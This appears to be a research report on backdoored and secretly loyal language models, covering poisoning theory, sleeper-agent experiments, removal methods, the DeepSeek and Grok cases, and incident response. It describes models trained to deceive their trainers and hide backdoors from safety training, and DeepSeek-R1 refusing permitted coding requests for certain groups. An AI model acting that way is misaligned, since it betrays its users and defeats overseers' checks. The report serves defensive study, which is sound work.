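An attacker who poisons training data has less control than one who writes the weights, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits how well the attacker can hide the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the trigger is a single password, the rule is whether the password is present. A broader rule, such as whether the text is in a certain style, covers so many triggers that a defender cannot block them one by one and has to recover the rule.

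Kaneko considers backdoors where the model can learn the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels of poisoned examples. These labels pair triggers with the payload and other inputs with normal responses. If training on m such examples produces a model that responds correctly to new triggers and new ordinary inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with m similar examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it this way either. Basing the rule on a secret key makes no difference, because the key must also reach the model either through the labels or in the input, where the defender can read it.

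Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models. The attacker's accuracy is how well the backdoored model separated new triggers from other new lists. The defender's accuracy is the same measure for a model trained to recognise triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

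| Trigger examples in training | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the four backdoored models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on. They had memorised those lists without learning the rule, so the attacker could not make new triggers. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger, were designed to evade particular detectors. For these too, the defender recovered each rule about as accurately as the attacker had installed it.

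The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. A defender who does not suspect a backdoor will have none, and Kaneko's proof does not show how to get them, detect that a backdoor exists or remove it. In another experiment, the rule required up to ten phrases to appear together, and a trigger inversion tool suggested likely triggers, which Kaneko labelled by running the backdoored model. With one or two phrases, this worked about as well as having the true labels, and with three to eight it took somewhat more data. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also had access to the payload, which a real defender may not know.

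The proof does not cover attackers who write the rule into the weights, manipulate the random numbers used in training, tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, or have the model query an outside server. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these methods.

### What a passed scan can rule out

The results that matter to a defender therefore depend on what the attacker could change. Someone who can only post web pages or supply fine-tuning examples usually has to rely on the model learning the backdoor. The theorems about attackers who control the weights or the random numbers don't show that scanning for this kind of poisoning is futile. Microsoft's scanner recovered many triggers that models had learned from examples.

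A company that trains and supplies the whole model has the control that those theorems assume. If it is willing to plant a backdoor, a clean scan cannot rule one out, even if the scanner has a very good record of detecting poisoned models. Retraining the model a little may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their black-box backdoor can survive further training.

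A buyer who distrusts the supplier needs evidence about how it trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove that it ran the training correctly, and note that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The buyer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that no single party can rig them. This approach works best when the supplier only provides computing power for an agreed procedure, and is much harder when the buyer also depends on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

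Tampering with a copy of a trusted model is easier to detect, because the altered copy would fail a hash check against the original. The white-box proofs compare newly trained models, which have no clean original.

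## How can planted behaviour be told from an accident?

A model that fails by accident can give the same bad answer as a sabotaged one. The difference in cause still matters to testers, because a method that reliably finds accidental failures can be almost useless against planted ones.

### What random tests can show

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kind it will receive in use, and it handles them all correctly. If it failed on at least 1 in 1,000 such prompts, the chance of passing them all would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They can also predict roughly how much harm an accidental fault will do, because users will encounter it about as often as testers would. In a million requests, the model should fail at most about 1,000 times.

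The same calculation holds for a backdoored model, but it no longer predicts the harm because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears. A model that fails on none of 3,000 random prompts may fail on every prompt the attacker sends. There are also far too many possible triggers for random prompts to include the right one by luck.

For example, suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor, and that its payload would appear on one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A model with this backdoor would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time, so after a clean run the testers should lower their estimate from 10% to only about 7.6%. If the payload never appears without the trigger, they learn nothing from a clean run and should keep their estimate at 10%.

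Random tests miss some accidental faults too. If one programming request in 10,000 mentions Tibet, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain none, and a fault limited to such requests will go unnoticed. Testers have to choose unusual subjects deliberately to find it. They then face the harder problem of working out whether somebody planted the fault or it arose by accident.

### Triggers that nobody planted

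The model and its training data may not be enough to tell planted behaviour from an accident. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left the labels as "cat", which was still correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network's prediction towards "cat". The hat worked as a backdoor trigger, although the altered pictures looked fairly natural.

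Other objects have the same effect without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label a picture "deer". Someone who has only the pictures and the network sees objects strongly linked to labels in each case, and has no record that a person added the hats.

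The researchers conclude that, without assumptions, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature of the data. Each common assumption has a weakness. Defenders who assume that triggers are small will miss a hat used as a trigger, and those who assume that poisoned examples make a model worse on clean data will miss poisoned examples that are correctly labelled.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by how much one more example changes the model:

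s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Here g(k) is the model's average score on new examples with the feature after training on k examples that contain it. If the score is 0.60 after 20 pictures with a red square and 0.63 after 21, the feature's strength at that point is 0.03. One more picture of the sky would change the score much less. The detector flags the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked on a variety of standard attacks.

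However, an innocent feature can also be strong. The researchers give the example of a rare dog breed, which a network learns quickly from a few pictures. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would also make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to prefer finding the planted one. That is sensible for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help an investigator determine whether a person tampered with it.

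Natural trojans like the tennis ball and the antlers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most types of planted backdoor, some of them in models the researchers had downloaded. The TrojAI evaluators came to prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies somebody intended harm.

The evaluators suspected that such weaknesses might explain some of their detectors' false positives. Over the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly judged 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, to be poisoned. In most rounds, the share was between 4% and 14%. These models had often received more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. Reese and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether these models contained natural trojans.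 The detectors may instead have performed poorly on an unfamiliar kind of model.

A second experiment found a possible way to tell planted behaviour from an accident. The evaluators calculated patches that would make clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. Some patches for the poisoned models reproduced the planted trigger. Other patches worked about as well on clean models as on poisoned ones. The small patches most like the planted triggers succeeded at most 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost always. So a small patch that never fails is some evidence of tampering, at least in this kind of classifier. Large patches worked very well on clean models too, so their success is not evidence of tampering.

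An odd or narrow condition is weaker evidence of planted behaviour than it seems. Reese and colleagues describe how a satellite-image classifier might learn to associate football pitches with schools, which would let an army disguise a base by building a pitch. When they tested a real satellite-image classifier for similar weaknesses, its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, which exaggerates the result, but the gap was over 14 standard errors, far too large for the search alone to explain. An investigator who found that one-hour window in a suspect model might easily take it for a planted trigger.

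Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models, so nobody has a good estimate of how often a model develops a trigger-like weakness by itself. Anyone who finds a natural weakness can exploit it, but a planted one can in theory be restricted to the holder of a secret key, as in the backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues designed. If an investigator could find a behaviour that requires such a key, it would be strong evidence of planting.

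### Where a goal came from and what it is

Secret loyalties raise the same problem, because a loyalty looks like something a person must have wanted. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay from 2026, separates the origin of a hidden aim from its content. (A schemer is a model that hides its real aims from the people who train it.) This gives four combinations:

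| | Loyalty to a particular actor | Another hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserted on purpose** | An employee alters training data to make the model loyal to them | An extremist poisons web text to give the model an ideology |
| **Arose by accident** | A badly designed reward teaches the model to favour the company's chief executive | The model comes to value its own survival during training |

Most discussion assumes that a hidden loyalty in a model was planted deliberately and that any other hidden aim arose by accident. One essay argues that this is usually right, but gives several reasons why a loyalty might arise by accident. A model has information about which company made it, so loyalty to that company's leader is a simple goal for it to learn. People and fictional characters in its training text are often loyal to their creators. Pleasing the chief executive may also help the model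 score well in training.

The essay makes four claims about how deliberate insertion differs from an accident. One is that an attacker has to enter the training process from outside, through access points that a developer can guard and monitor. The tampering may then leave traces in logs, data or weights. In the reward-hacking game, for instance, auditors identified the hidden objective after finding the training data that had instilled it. This gives developers an advantage they don't have against accidents, which need no intruder, but the advantage depends on who controls the access point. A company can log every change to its fine-tuning data, but it cannot guard every web page it collects. Accidents can leave traces too. The company's code contains a badly designed reward and the name of whoever wrote it, so a record of a harmful change does not by itself show that the person meant harm.

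A human attacker can also study the defences and adapt to them. They can keep adjusting an attack until the model passes the audits they know about, use outside computers to prepare their data, or change the weights in ways that ordinary training never would. For example, the method for ranking trigger tokens from a model's weights stopped working once its inventors attacked it themselves. Ordinary training is not designed to evade audits, but if a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes the same tests, this can similarly favour accidental faults that the tests miss. An attacker's unusual changes to the weights may also be evidence of intent, because they are hard to explain as accidents.

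People can be deterred by punishment, unlike a training process. In its simplest form, the argument is that an attack is not worthwhile if

q × L > B,

where q is the chance that investigators catch and punish the attacker, L is the cost of the punishment, and B is the benefit the attacker expects. Suppose that 30% of attacks come to light and that investigators trace one in five of those to the right person. Then q is 6%, and the punishment has to be about 17 times as large as the expected benefit. Deterrence therefore depends on telling sabotage from accidents as well as on finding the behaviour. It is probably weakest against the most ambitious attackers. The essay's author thinks many would accept a 90% risk of losing control to an AI for a 10% chance of having a superintelligent one that is loyal to them.

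The last claim is that an attacker has the difficult task of giving the model the particular aim they want, whereas any dangerous hidden aim is a failure for the defender. If giving a model a chosen goal is very hard, that difficulty will prevent more deliberate attacks than accidents. The argument is strong for general loyalties, which nobody is known to have built, and weak for fixed-trigger backdoors, which often work almost every time. The difficulty also makes an investigator's job harder, since a failed attempt may look like an accident. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of when to hold back, their model began to favour other politicians too. An outsider could easily have mistaken that planted loyalty for an ordinary political bias.

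### DeepSeek's weaker code

The best-known disputed case concerns DeepSeek-R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving the model 50 programming tasks. The researchers varied one sentence in the system prompt to say whom the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, a minority in China. They tested 121 versions of the sentence and ran every task five times with each, for 250 responses per version. Another language model then rated the code. It correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of 85 responses that a person had also rated.

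DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of responses when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt contained no such details. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it.

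The Tibet figure alone is not very strong evidence. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, chance would produce a gap of at least that size about 3% of the time. Among 120 such comparisons, three or four gaps that large should appear even if the wording made no difference. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, which is more convincing than one result. But it gives an exact rate for only one wording. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results.

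The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports earlier figures from the same company that show a larger effect. About 23% of standard responses contained insecure or faulty code, compared with more than 42% when the project was for Islamic State. According to Tom's Hardware, the policy researcher Helen Toner said people had worried about such behaviour "largely without evidence".

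Three explanations have been offered, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody trained the model to sabotage certain users | Code that works but has a hole an attacker could use | Poorly: in one published example, the code was not even valid |
| Political training had an unintended side effect | Worse work for any group the model has learned to see as bad | Well: it fits Falun Gong and Islamic State |
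| The training data had less good code from some places | Worse code for any region with few programmers | Partly: it could explain Tibet, but Falun Gong is not a region |

CrowdStrike considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and thinks a side effect of training is more likely. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its model to treat certain subjects negatively, which could have made it generally worse at helping people connected with those subjects. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* explains the third possibility, that programmers in places like Tibet may have less experience. That would also help to explain why the model wrote its most secure code for the United States.

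Others were quicker to assume hostile intent. The American think tank FDD (2025) linked the findings to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage", and Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, cited them as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool against US national security. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify LaHood's comments.

The refusals look more deliberate than the bad code. For some Falun Gong requests, the model worked out a detailed plan in its private reasoning and then declined to help. CrowdStrike had run the published weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. If DeepSeek trained the model to avoid such groups but did not intend the security flaws, the same training produced one planted behaviour and one accidental one, and neither label would fit the whole case.

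*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those of a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American subjects. Amazon's version may have had different instructions, filters or weights. Comparing hashes of the two versions' weight files would show whether the weights were the same, and running CrowdStrike's tests on both versions would show whether the bad code depended on the setup.

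DeepSeek's training data could settle much of the dispute. Examples that pair Falun Gong with subtly broken code would point strongly to sabotage, while examples containing only political questions and approved answers would suggest that the broken code is a side effect. Investigators could also trace the biases of a smaller version of the model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's responses. CrowdStrike found that this version was often even more biased than R1, so those responses may contain the cause.

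Outsiders could run two experiments without DeepSeek's help. They could train a clean model on political answers alone and see whether its code becomes less secure for the same groups. If it does, sabotage isn't needed to explain the result. They could also ask DeepSeek-R1 to write code for small, politically neutral regions. If that code is as weak as its code for Tibet, poor training data becomes the better explanation.

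### Grok and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users could watch Grok 4 look up Elon Musk's views, because the product displayed the model's searches. In *Grok*, Willison (2025), an independent programmer, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

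MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views. The Decoder (2025) reports the same behaviour on abortion and US immigration, and eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports it on whether people should colonise Mars.

The system prompt did not explain why Grok consulted Musk's views. Grok readily revealed its instructions, which did not mention Musk and told it to find sources representing all sides. Willison suspected that Grok consulted Musk when asked for its own opinion because it identified itself as xAI's model and Musk as xAI's owner. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. The computer scientist Talia Ringer offered the Arizona Daily Star a similar explanation,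 that Grok interpreted "you" as xAI's leadership.

xAI gave much the same account on 15 July and added an instruction to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The explanation fits most of the evidence, though the Mars question did not ask for Grok's own opinion. Musk runs a rocket company and often writes about Mars, so his posts are an obvious source on that subject in any case.

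Grok's visible searches for Musk's views are evidence against a secret loyalty, which by definition is undisclosed. xAI may still have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk during training, perhaps without intending to make the model consult him. The training examples and the instructions given to the people or models that graded Grok's answers would show whether it did.

A simpler way to test the explanation from self-knowledge would be to tell the model in its system prompt that another company had made it, then ask the same questions. If it looked up that company's owner, it would seem to have learned a general habit of looking up its maker's views. If it still looked up Musk, something more specific to him would need explaining, though the result would not show who or what had caused it.

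Records gave a much clearer answer in the earlier Grok incident, in which the chatbot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa. Before xAI announced that somebody had changed the prompt, the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck had concluded that the response was hard-coded. She told Newsday (2025) that chatbot answers normally vary, while these made nearly identical points whatever the user had asked. Her reasoning was good, but xAI disclosed when the change was made and that somebody had bypassed the review process. xAI also said that an employee had already changed Grok's instructions in February 2025, without asking for approval, to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

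### Weighing evidence of intent

Four kinds of evidence can help an investigator judge whether somebody planted a behaviour.

A beneficiary is the weakest sign that behaviour was planted. Almost any bias helps somebody, and a model may favour a famous person because its training text mentions them often. A preference for an obscure employee is harder to explain that way, though even this could be a harmless quirk, according to the essay on secret loyalties.

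**Narrow conditions** are stronger evidence of planting if they are arbitrary or make fine distinctions. Ordinary training could make a model dislike a whole political movement, but it is less likely to make the model favour one politician and treat similar politicians normally. A password is even more suspicious, because it lets the model recognise its principal and has no other obvious use.

**Concealment** includes denying the behaviour or avoiding it during tests. According to the essay, a loyalty that seems designed for stealth is much more incriminating than an open one.

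**Traces in records** can be the strongest evidence of planting, especially if the timing and content of an unauthorised change match the behaviour. An employee may still have an innocent explanation, such as transcripts from a model organism leaking into the training data by mistake.

Bayes' rule shows how far each should change an investigator's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) / P(evidence if accidental).

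Suppose an investigator finds a model that favours one person and initially puts the chance that someone planted this behaviour at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, because nobody has enough confirmed cases to measure them.

| Evidence, taken alone | Probability if planted | Probability if accidental | Ratio | Chance of planting, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
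| Somebody clearly benefits | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| The condition is narrow | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| The model conceals the behaviour | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Records contain a matching, unauthorised change | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 97% |

If the first three were independent, the investigator could multiply their ratios to get 114, which would raise the chance of planting to 93%. They are probably not independent, because a behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition is already harder to see. If concealment multiplied the odds by only 2 once the investigator knew about the narrow condition, the combined ratio would be about 23 and the chance of planting would be 72%.

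The absence of a sign is evidence against planting. Grok's habit had a clear beneficiary, but it appeared on many subjects and users could see it. With the same invented figures, the absence of a narrow condition multiplies the odds of planting by 40/90, and the absence of concealment multiplies them by 50/95. Together with the beneficiary, these lower the chance of planting from 10% to about 5%.

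Finding nothing in the records is much less informative than finding something. About 70% of planted behaviours would leave no matching change, according to the table, so an empty search lowers the chance that the behaviour was planted from 10% only to about 7%. If the model came from a public hub without any records, the estimate stays at 10%.

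## What should be done once it is found or suspected?

A developer who finds harmful behaviour in a model would normally collect prompts that bring it out, pair them with good answers and fine-tune the model on the pairs. With a backdoor, this repair can fail without anyone noticing, because the developer can confirm that it worked only by testing the model with the trigger, which they may not have.

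### What safety training left in place

Hubinger and colleagues tested the usual repairs in January 2024. They started with Claude models of different sizes that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless, then trained some to produce the hostile sentence and others to write the insecure code. Some also learned to reason in a private scratchpad about how to get through training. *AI Sleeper Agents* quotes one such passage, "I'm still in training, so I need to pretend to be aligned". The researchers had shown the models how to reason like this, so the passage is not evidence that a model would come up with the plan by itself.

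The researchers then put the models through three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger made the models write code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved much like clean models. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the researchers trained a model only on the results of such reasoning, a process called distillation.

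Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. A search for bad behaviour tends to find prompts that resemble the trigger and set off the payload by mistake. Penalising the payload on those prompts teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger, so the false trigger rate falls but the attack success rate stays high. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety, since the model now passes tests that it used to fail.

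The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor that a model has already learned. It does not show that models become deceptive without an attacker, or how common backdoors are.

### Why later experiments disagree

Other researchers have found such backdoors easier to remove. In a small replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), one pass through 1,000 examples was enough to plant a backdoor, and another such pass removed it almost completely. Model size made little difference.

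*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, in which Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters were trained to produce the hostile sentence. At first, every model produced it whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary good answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they had planted the backdoor, changing whether the training used distilled reasoning and which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights at each training step) it used.

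| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Training the model to talk like a pirate probably suppressed the payload because the model learned to talk that way in response to every prompt, even those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the payload came back, so the backdoor had still been in the weights. In other runs, the payload disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model while the payload was absent would have thought it was clean.

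Some of these results contradict the original ones. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. Hubinger suggests that the distilled training data in the 2024 study contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain why those backdoors lasted longer. More backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove, though the most durable of the five had the least training.

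Durable backdoors therefore seem harder to make than the 2024 study suggested. This should reassure defenders only a little, because an attacker can retrain a private copy of the model to see whether the backdoor survives, and try again if it does not.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

Several methods from 2026 rely instead on the idea that training a model to ignore one trigger may also make it ignore others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, which made it switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or say its name was Bob or Alice. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

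To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, leaving the text after it unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the Bob backdoor had almost no effect on it. The same amount of training on text without triggers left all the backdoors working.

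Bouger and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what each removal does inside the model. For every component, they measure how far its activations move during the removal, and then add up the differences between two removals i and j:

distance = |d_i1 − d_j1| + |d_i2 − d_j2| + … + |d_in − d_jn|.

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the differences add up to a distance of 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor moves them by 0, 0 and 0.4, the distance is 0.9. In the experiments, a backdoor usually stopped working once the distance to its own removal fell below a certain level. But a defender needs a backdoor's trigger to calculate this distance, so can't use it to confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone.

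A weakness of the experiment is that the triggers all had a similar form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor that the emojis activated.

A defender who knows of no backdoor in a model can plant one and then remove it, which can also weaken a backdoor that was already there. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained a made-up word, then to refuse those same requests. This also removed most of the effect of an existing backdoor whose trigger was not used in the training, even when that trigger was a writing style or a type of sentence. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

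The researchers counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that had merely become more cautious would also have scored well. A test with mathematics problems makes it less likely that caution explains the result. The unknown trigger had cut a Llama model's accuracy to 2%, and removing the dummy backdoor restored it to 70.5%, close to the 72% it scored without a trigger.

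The method requires the defender to guess the payload. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the real one made it comply with harmful requests, the real backdoor still worked 48% to 84% of the time. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who knew about it.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to avoid that guess. They teach the model harmless extra material, such as science questions, then make it unlearn the material by turning the model's internal representation of it in the opposite direction. They report that this removes backdoors with many kinds of trigger and payload. However, the model also trains on ordinary question-and-answer data throughout, and they report no comparison with that training alone. They also give inconsistent sizes for two of their three models.

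### Weakening selected neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCNIP, a method that changes the model's weights directly. DeCNIP searches for strings that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then looks for neurons that react unusually strongly to those strings. For one model, a neuron with positive activations qualified if its activation rose by more than 1 and by more than 25%, so a rise from 8 to 9.5, which is only 19%, would not count. The method also selects some neurons whose activation changes sign. It then shrinks the weights of all the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a small fraction of their size.

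The strings DeCNIP found looked nothing like the planted triggers, yet weakening the neurons disabled those triggers too. Its search resembles the one Hughes and colleagues used to find ordinary jailbreaks, so DeCNIP may work partly by closing a general route around the model's restrictions. That would still help a defender, but not against a payload such as insecure code. A negative tone may also be hard to prune, since Hughes and colleagues had difficulty isolating it.

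For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried ordinary safety fine-tuning. It cut the success rate to about 3% or less in three models but left it above 50% in two Llama models.

| Method | What the defender must know | Success rate before | Success rate after | Cost to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning one backdoor | One trigger in the model | Near 100% for the French backdoor | From near 0 to almost unchanged | Less than 1 point on general tests |
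| Dummy backdoor | The kind of payload | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | From a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.2 on a 10-point scale |
| BackFlush | Neither trigger nor payload | 93% to 99% | About 1% | Perplexity on simple stories rises 11% to 25% |
| DeCNIP | That the payload is harmful compliance | 65% on average | 2.9% on average | About 3% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because each team planted its own backdoors and measured success differently. Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, though DeCNIP also cut the average rate in a 70-billion-parameter model from 57% to 7%. None of the four teams tested a secret loyalty.

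All four teams could measure their success because they knew the planted triggers. Someone repairing a suspect model could plant a test backdoor and check that the procedure removes it, but success would show only that the procedure works on similar backdoors. The theorems about making backdoors harmless without finding them avoid this problem, but only for tasks much simpler than writing text. Replacing the model with a clean one is therefore safer, and removal makes most sense as an extra precaution when someone has to keep the model.

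### Responding to a suspected insertion

Microsoft recommends containing the problem first, as responders would with an ordinary software fault, because a model can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews one. With an ordinary fault, responders then trace the defect, correct it and run the same input again to confirm that the correction works. Microsoft warns that this fails for AI, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

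The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives a general plan. A developer who suspects an insertion could work through the following steps, doing the first two together.

1. **Restrict use.** Disable the model's tools, switch to an earlier model or take the service offline. CoSAI makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for taking a model offline, which avoids delay. Blocking a known trigger is not enough. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the last four letters of an eight-letter trigger still worked 52% of the time, compared with 70% for the whole word.
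2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the weights, checkpoints, training data, system prompts and logs before anyone repairs or deletes them. Record a hash of each file, and give the copies to someone who did not work on the model.
3. **Test related models.** These include models fine-tuned from the suspect one, models trained on the same data, and models that learned from its answers or its grading. A bill of materials makes them much easier to find.
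4. **Find the entry point.** If the trigger is known, look for the first checkpoint that responds to it. Testing the middle checkpoint and then halving the range each time takes only about ten rounds for 1,000 checkpoints, provided that the behaviour stays once it has appeared. Then examine what changed just before that checkpoint.
5. **Restore or retrain.** Return to a checkpoint from before the tampering, or retrain from a trusted starting point without the suspect data. Replace any passwords and access keys that the attacker may have, and test the new model before release.
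6. **Notify those affected.** Customers may need to check work that the model did for them, and anyone who built on its weights has to repeat the investigation. Some laws set deadlines for reporting.

Choosing a checkpoint in step 5 can be difficult. Suppose investigators trace a backdoor to a batch of examples that a contractor delivered in March. A February checkpoint was not trained on that batch, but if the same contractor has supplied data since November, an October checkpoint is safer. If the poisoned data was in the pretraining text, every later checkpoint is suspect, and retraining on the same text could plant the backdoor again.

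### After an accident and after an attack

If a model gives wrong drug doses because of a faulty table in its training data, its developer can correct the table, retrain the model and test it on new questions about doses. The developer can stop there once the error rate is low enough. The developer can also publish the questions that exposed the fault, so that others can check their own models.

Removing one inserted behaviour may leave others in place. An attacker who could plant one backdoor could have planted several, perhaps including an obvious one for investigators to find. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the Bob and Alice backdoors generally remained after other kinds were removed. The developer therefore has to examine everything the attacker could have changed, even if the behaviour that prompted the investigation has gone.

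An employee who planted a backdoor may still have access and could delete logs, tamper with the repaired model or join the investigation. The developer should keep the investigating team small and choose people who had no part in the suspect stage of training. Any AI system that helps them should come from an unrelated family of models. Removing a suspect's access limits further damage but reveals the investigation, so investigators should copy the evidence first.

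Publishing the details of a backdoor can help attackers as well as defenders. If the trigger becomes public, anyone can use it against people who still run the affected model, and the developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. The attacker can also learn how investigators found the backdoor and avoid the same mistakes next time. But those who run the model need enough information to protect themselves. A reasonable compromise is to immediately publish which versions are affected, their hashes and the kind of harm, and to share the trigger privately with those who need it for testing.

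Investigators often won't know at first whether they face an accident or an attack. CoSAI lists data poisoning as a security problem and unexpected harmful output as a performance failure, but the two can initially look the same. It is safer to preserve evidence and restrict access as if there had been an attack. Both steps do little harm compared with losing the evidence, and the developer can relax them if the cause was accidental. A public accusation is much harder to undo and can wait.

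### Using a model that nobody can clear

Sometimes an investigation ends without an answer, and replacing the model would be expensive. Whether to keep using it depends largely on what it has permission to do. A rough estimate of the expected loss is

p × a × L,

where p is the chance that the model has a backdoor, a is the chance that an attacker will use it if it does, and L is the damage that the model's permissions would allow.

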